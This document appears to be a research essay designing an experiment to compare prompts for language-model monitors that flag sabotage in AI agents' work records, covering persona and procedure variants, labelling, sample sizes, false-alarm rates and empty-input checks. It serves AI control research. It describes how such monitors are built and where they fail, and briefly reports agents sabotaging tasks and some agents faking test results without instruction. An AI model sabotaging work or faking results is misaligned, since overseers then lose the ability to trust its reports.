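In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a set of rules decided when a language model should audit an agent's actions. Tuning the rules and the audit prompt together raised the hit rate from 37.0% to 72.8% and cut the false alarm rate from 13.2% to 5.9%. By the standard formulas, d′ rose from about 0.8 to 2.2, which is clearly more than a threshold shift. The rules may explain most of the improvement, because they determined what the auditor examined.

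Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of each part of a prompt. The researchers removed sections one at a time from a long prompt for grading 1,094 records of coding agents, mostly for carelessness such as exposed passwords. Removing the instruction to reason in writing hurt performance most, raising the average error by 0.25 points on a ten-point scale and lowering the correlation with the reference ranking by 0.07. Removing the scoring guide raised the error by 0.08 points but left the ranking almost unchanged, so the guide mainly helped calibration. The researchers never removed the introduction that describes the monitor's role.

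As of December 2026, no published test on sabotage data seems to have varied only the monitor's role. Yang and colleagues came closest, but they changed the role, the procedure and the hints together.

### A test that would separate the parts

Eight versions of the prompt would cover every combination of these three choices:

| What varies | Plain version | Adversarial version |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A reviewer | A specialist in attacking systems |
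| Stated expectation | The record may or may not contain sabotage | The record probably contains sabotage |
| Search procedure | Read the record and judge it | List the agent's actions, work out how each could do harm, and check its explanations before judging |

Testing all eight would show, for example, whether the persona helps only when the monitor also has a procedure. Each prompt should use the same definition of sabotage and require written reasoning before a score. Averaging several ten-point scores would reduce ties. All eight should also have the same token budget, so that an adversarial prompt can't outperform the others just by making the monitor work longer, as one did in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. A ninth prompt could require an equally long but neutral procedure, such as summarising every action, to test whether the adversarial search adds anything beyond careful reading.

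The monitors should read four kinds of record:

| Record | Correct response | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged work | Flag it and name the fault | Detection |
| An honest version of the same task | Pass it | Ordinary false alarms |
| An honest bug with a similar effect | Report a bug but not sabotage | Whether the monitor can judge intent |
| Harmless work that looks suspicious | Pass it | Whether the monitor reacts only to appearances |

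An honest bug and a sabotaged change can contain the same code, so the designer should check that the rest of the record holds some evidence of intent. Storf and colleagues could create artificial honest errors for tuning their monitors by instructing a harmless agent to act clumsily. The suspicious-looking work should include honest experiments with surprising results. Surprise is weak evidence of sabotage, since researchers who predicted the findings of six experiments in Shenoy and colleagues' study got only about 40% fully right.

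Labels need care as well. Storf and colleagues checked whether each agent had completed its harmful task, and dropped the 49% of attempts that failed. This made the labels reliable but excluded failed sabotage, which a real monitor should also catch. In *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors*, some agents with no harmful instructions still faked test results. The researchers used language models to help find mislabelled records, and acknowledged that the remaining errors would tend to be ones that models find hard to spot. People who know what each agent did should fix the labels before any monitor reads the records. They should also avoid keeping or dropping records because of a monitor's verdict, which is a possible weakness of MOSAIC-Bench.

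The main outcome should be the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, reported with the AUC. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), which tested agents that look for harmful training in other models, shows why one number is not enough. Two versions of the auditor both had an AUC of 0.811, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, one caught 4.2% of the attacks and the other caught 56.2%. At 5%, they caught nearly the same share (59.5% and 60.1%).

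The test should also measure how well calibrated the monitor's scores are after adjusting them to a realistic base rate, and whether the monitor named the right fault. Shenoy and colleagues gave full credit for identifying the fault only if the auditor's proposed fix would have solved the problem. Graders should apply the same standard without knowing which prompt produced the answer.

### How many records the test needs

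Suppose the plain prompt catches 60% of sabotage and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. If each prompt gets its own set of records, the number of sabotaged records per prompt is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. This gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 350. Eight prompts would need about 2,800 sabotaged records.

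Giving every prompt the same records requires far fewer records than giving each prompt its own. The comparison between two prompts then depends on the records that only one of them catches. If 14% of the sabotaged records are caught only by the adversarial prompt and 4% only by the plain one, about 140 sabotaged records are enough for all the prompts together. If those figures are 20% and 10%, the number rises to about 230. Using 350 shared records would make it possible to detect smaller effects.

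These should be 350 different tasks, because several sabotaged versions of one task are not independent. Shenoy and colleagues collected 104 audits, but their AUC has a wide interval partly because the audits covered only ten experiments.

Estimating the false-alarm rate takes more data than estimating the hit rate. Ten false alarms among 1,000 harmless records give an estimate of 1%, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the monitor catches 60% of sabotage and one record in 1,000 contains sabotage, that interval implies that between 3% and 11% of alerts would be correct.

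This uncertainty also affects the comparison of hit rates. Suppose a monitor would catch 60% of sabotage at a true false-alarm rate of exactly 1%. If the researchers set its cut-off using a sample of harmless records, the true rate may differ from 1%, and the hit rate will change with it. The last column shows how much it could change under the equal-variance model:

| Harmless records | False alarms | 95% interval for the true rate | Corresponding hit rates |
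|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5–1.8% | 50–69% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8–1.2% | 57–63% |

With 1,000 harmless records, an error in the cut-off could therefore look like the ten-point improvement the test is meant to detect. Using the same harmless records for every prompt removes only some of this error. A sensible plan would be to screen all the prompts on 1,000 harmless records, then run the plain prompt and the most promising adversarial prompt on 10,000 new harmless records. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless records, even if the monitor raised no false alarms.

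### Identical and empty inputs

The test should also include inputs with nothing to find, such as a proposed change whose old and new versions are identical, or an empty record. If a monitor reports sabotage in such a change, its evidence must be fabricated. The prompts should ask about the change itself, because the surrounding code could contain a real flaw.

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, used this kind of check on models that choose the better of two answers. When the answers were identical, two Qwen models never preferred either one in 102 pairs. The true rate of such preferences could still be as high as 2.9%, so a thorough check would need more pairs. In an earlier experiment, Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie for all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts, but chose a winner in all 40 trials with empty inputs and all 40 with only spaces. Researchers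 should report results for these kinds of input separately, since a failure on empty inputs may not affect ordinary work. Repeating one empty prompt 40 times also provides much less evidence than testing 40 different texts.

A monitor can pass these checks and still be poor at detection. With Qwen2.5-32B, neither the neutral prompt nor a stricter one produced false preferences between identical answers, but the stricter prompt cut correct choices between different answers from 82% to 59%. An adversarial role is more likely to cause false alarms. If it makes a monitor describe attacks in unchanged code, the monitor may also be inventing faults in some of the cases where it correctly flags sabotage. Grading whether it named the right fault would show how many.
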